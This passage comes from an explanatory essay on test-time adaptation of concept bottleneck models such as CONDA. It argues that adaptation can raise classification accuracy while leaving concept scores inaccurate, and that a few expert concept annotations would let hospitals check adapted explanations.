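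Choi and colleagues did not compare the adapted scores with human annotations. Xu and colleagues left concept accuracy blank for CONDA because the method does not predict concepts directly. But raw scores are enough to calculate a ranking measure such as ROC-AUC, which Debole and colleagues used to evaluate concepts. Waterbirds would be a convenient place to start because it records whether each background is land or water. If the scores for land-related concepts separated the two backgrounds less well after adaptation, the concept names would describe those scores less accurately.

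Xu and colleagues did make such a comparison for their own method, which adapts a model during training, using labelled images from the original source and unlabelled images from the new one. The method encourages concept representations to be similar across the two sources but does not force them to match, because some concepts may be more common in one source than in the other. The table compares the method with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The F1 score measures concept accuracy, counting both missed concepts and false alarms.

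| Test | Concept F1, ordinary | Concept F1, adapted | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with reversed backgrounds | 83.9% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 72.9% | 97.2% | 49.7% | 95.2% |

On the digits, both the concepts and the answers improved, but on the birds, accuracy rose by 18 points while the concepts barely improved. A developer who saw only the last two columns could not have told these cases apart.

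Ordinary test-time adaptation has the same problem. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared heat maps of the image regions a network relied on before and after adaptation, in 2,958 runs on tissue images. Its stability index is 1 if a heat map stays the same. One method changed the ROC-AUC by just 0.001 but had a stability of 0.85. Another left the heat maps unchanged while the ROC-AUC fell by 0.134. These results show that explanations and accuracy can change independently, although heat maps are not concepts and a stable one may have been wrong to begin with.

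### The original concepts may be wrong too

The best argument for CONDA is that concept scores can become wrong even when nothing changes them. A detector for blue cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, stops working when another laboratory's stain turns the cytoplasm pink. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that even correct concept values entered by a person can fail on unfamiliar images because of leakage. If the original scores are already wrong, changing them may make the explanation more faithful.

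This argument works well when the images look different but still show the same things. Suppose blur lowers the "webbed feet" score of most ducks from 0.8 to 0.5. The ducks still have webbed feet, so if the guesses are mostly right, moving the scores back towards 0.8 makes them more accurate.

Alignment works badly when the contents of the images change. In the Waterbirds test, a landbird stands in front of water. Suppose the program correctly guesses "landbird". Landbirds had low scores for water in training, so alignment pushes this bird's "water" score down, although the water is visible. Choi and colleagues' own results fit this account. When they used alignment alone on Waterbirds with a weak penalty on changes, accuracy on the worse class fell almost to zero. A strong penalty nearly preserved the original performance.

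CONDA does not check which kind of change has occurred, and a hospital may face both at once, with a new scanner and a different mix of patients. Users can't see on the screen that the vector for "webbed feet" has moved, because its label stays the same. The score can also depend on which images arrived earlier, so the same scan might receive different explanations on different days. As with realigned concepts, the program could also show the original score, which takes only one multiplication by the saved matrix $C_s$.

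### A few labels from the new source

A little human labelling would replace much of the guessing. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses as few as four images per class from the new source, with true diagnoses but no concept annotations. The program compares each concept's activations with saved averages for the same class. If a concept differs too much in more than half the classes, the program sets its activation to 0. If it differs too much in fewer classes and is normally active there, the program doubles its activation.

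With four images per class, accuracy on one new set of white blood cells rose from 37.4% to 55.0%, while accuracy on the original cells stayed above 99%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy on the new cells to 75.7% but lowered it to 63.0% on the original cells.

The changes He and colleagues make are easier to follow than CONDA's, because the encoder and label predictor stay the same and the program can list the multipliers. But the new values don't describe the cells any better. Multiplying by 0 marks a feature as absent, when the program has established only that its detector is unreliable. Doubling an activation reflects how the concept usually behaves in a class and adds no new evidence about this cell. He and colleagues checked faithfulness with heat maps, which can show that the network uses the part of the image containing the cell, but not whether it identifies the colour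 correctly.

Different concepts can also lead to the same diagnosis, so diagnoses alone can't determine which concepts are correct. Annotating some concepts would address this problem directly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a method that spreads a few expert annotations to similar images, using the features of a model like CLIP to measure similarity. Even when experts annotated only a small part of the data, the concepts were substantially more accurate than those labelled entirely by machine. The method can also select which concepts experts should annotate next.

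Concept annotations would let a hospital compare the original and adapted scores on its own images, and discard an adaptation that improved the answers by making the concept scores less accurate. They would not guarantee a correct label predictor, because, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out, a model can predict its concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rule for combining them.
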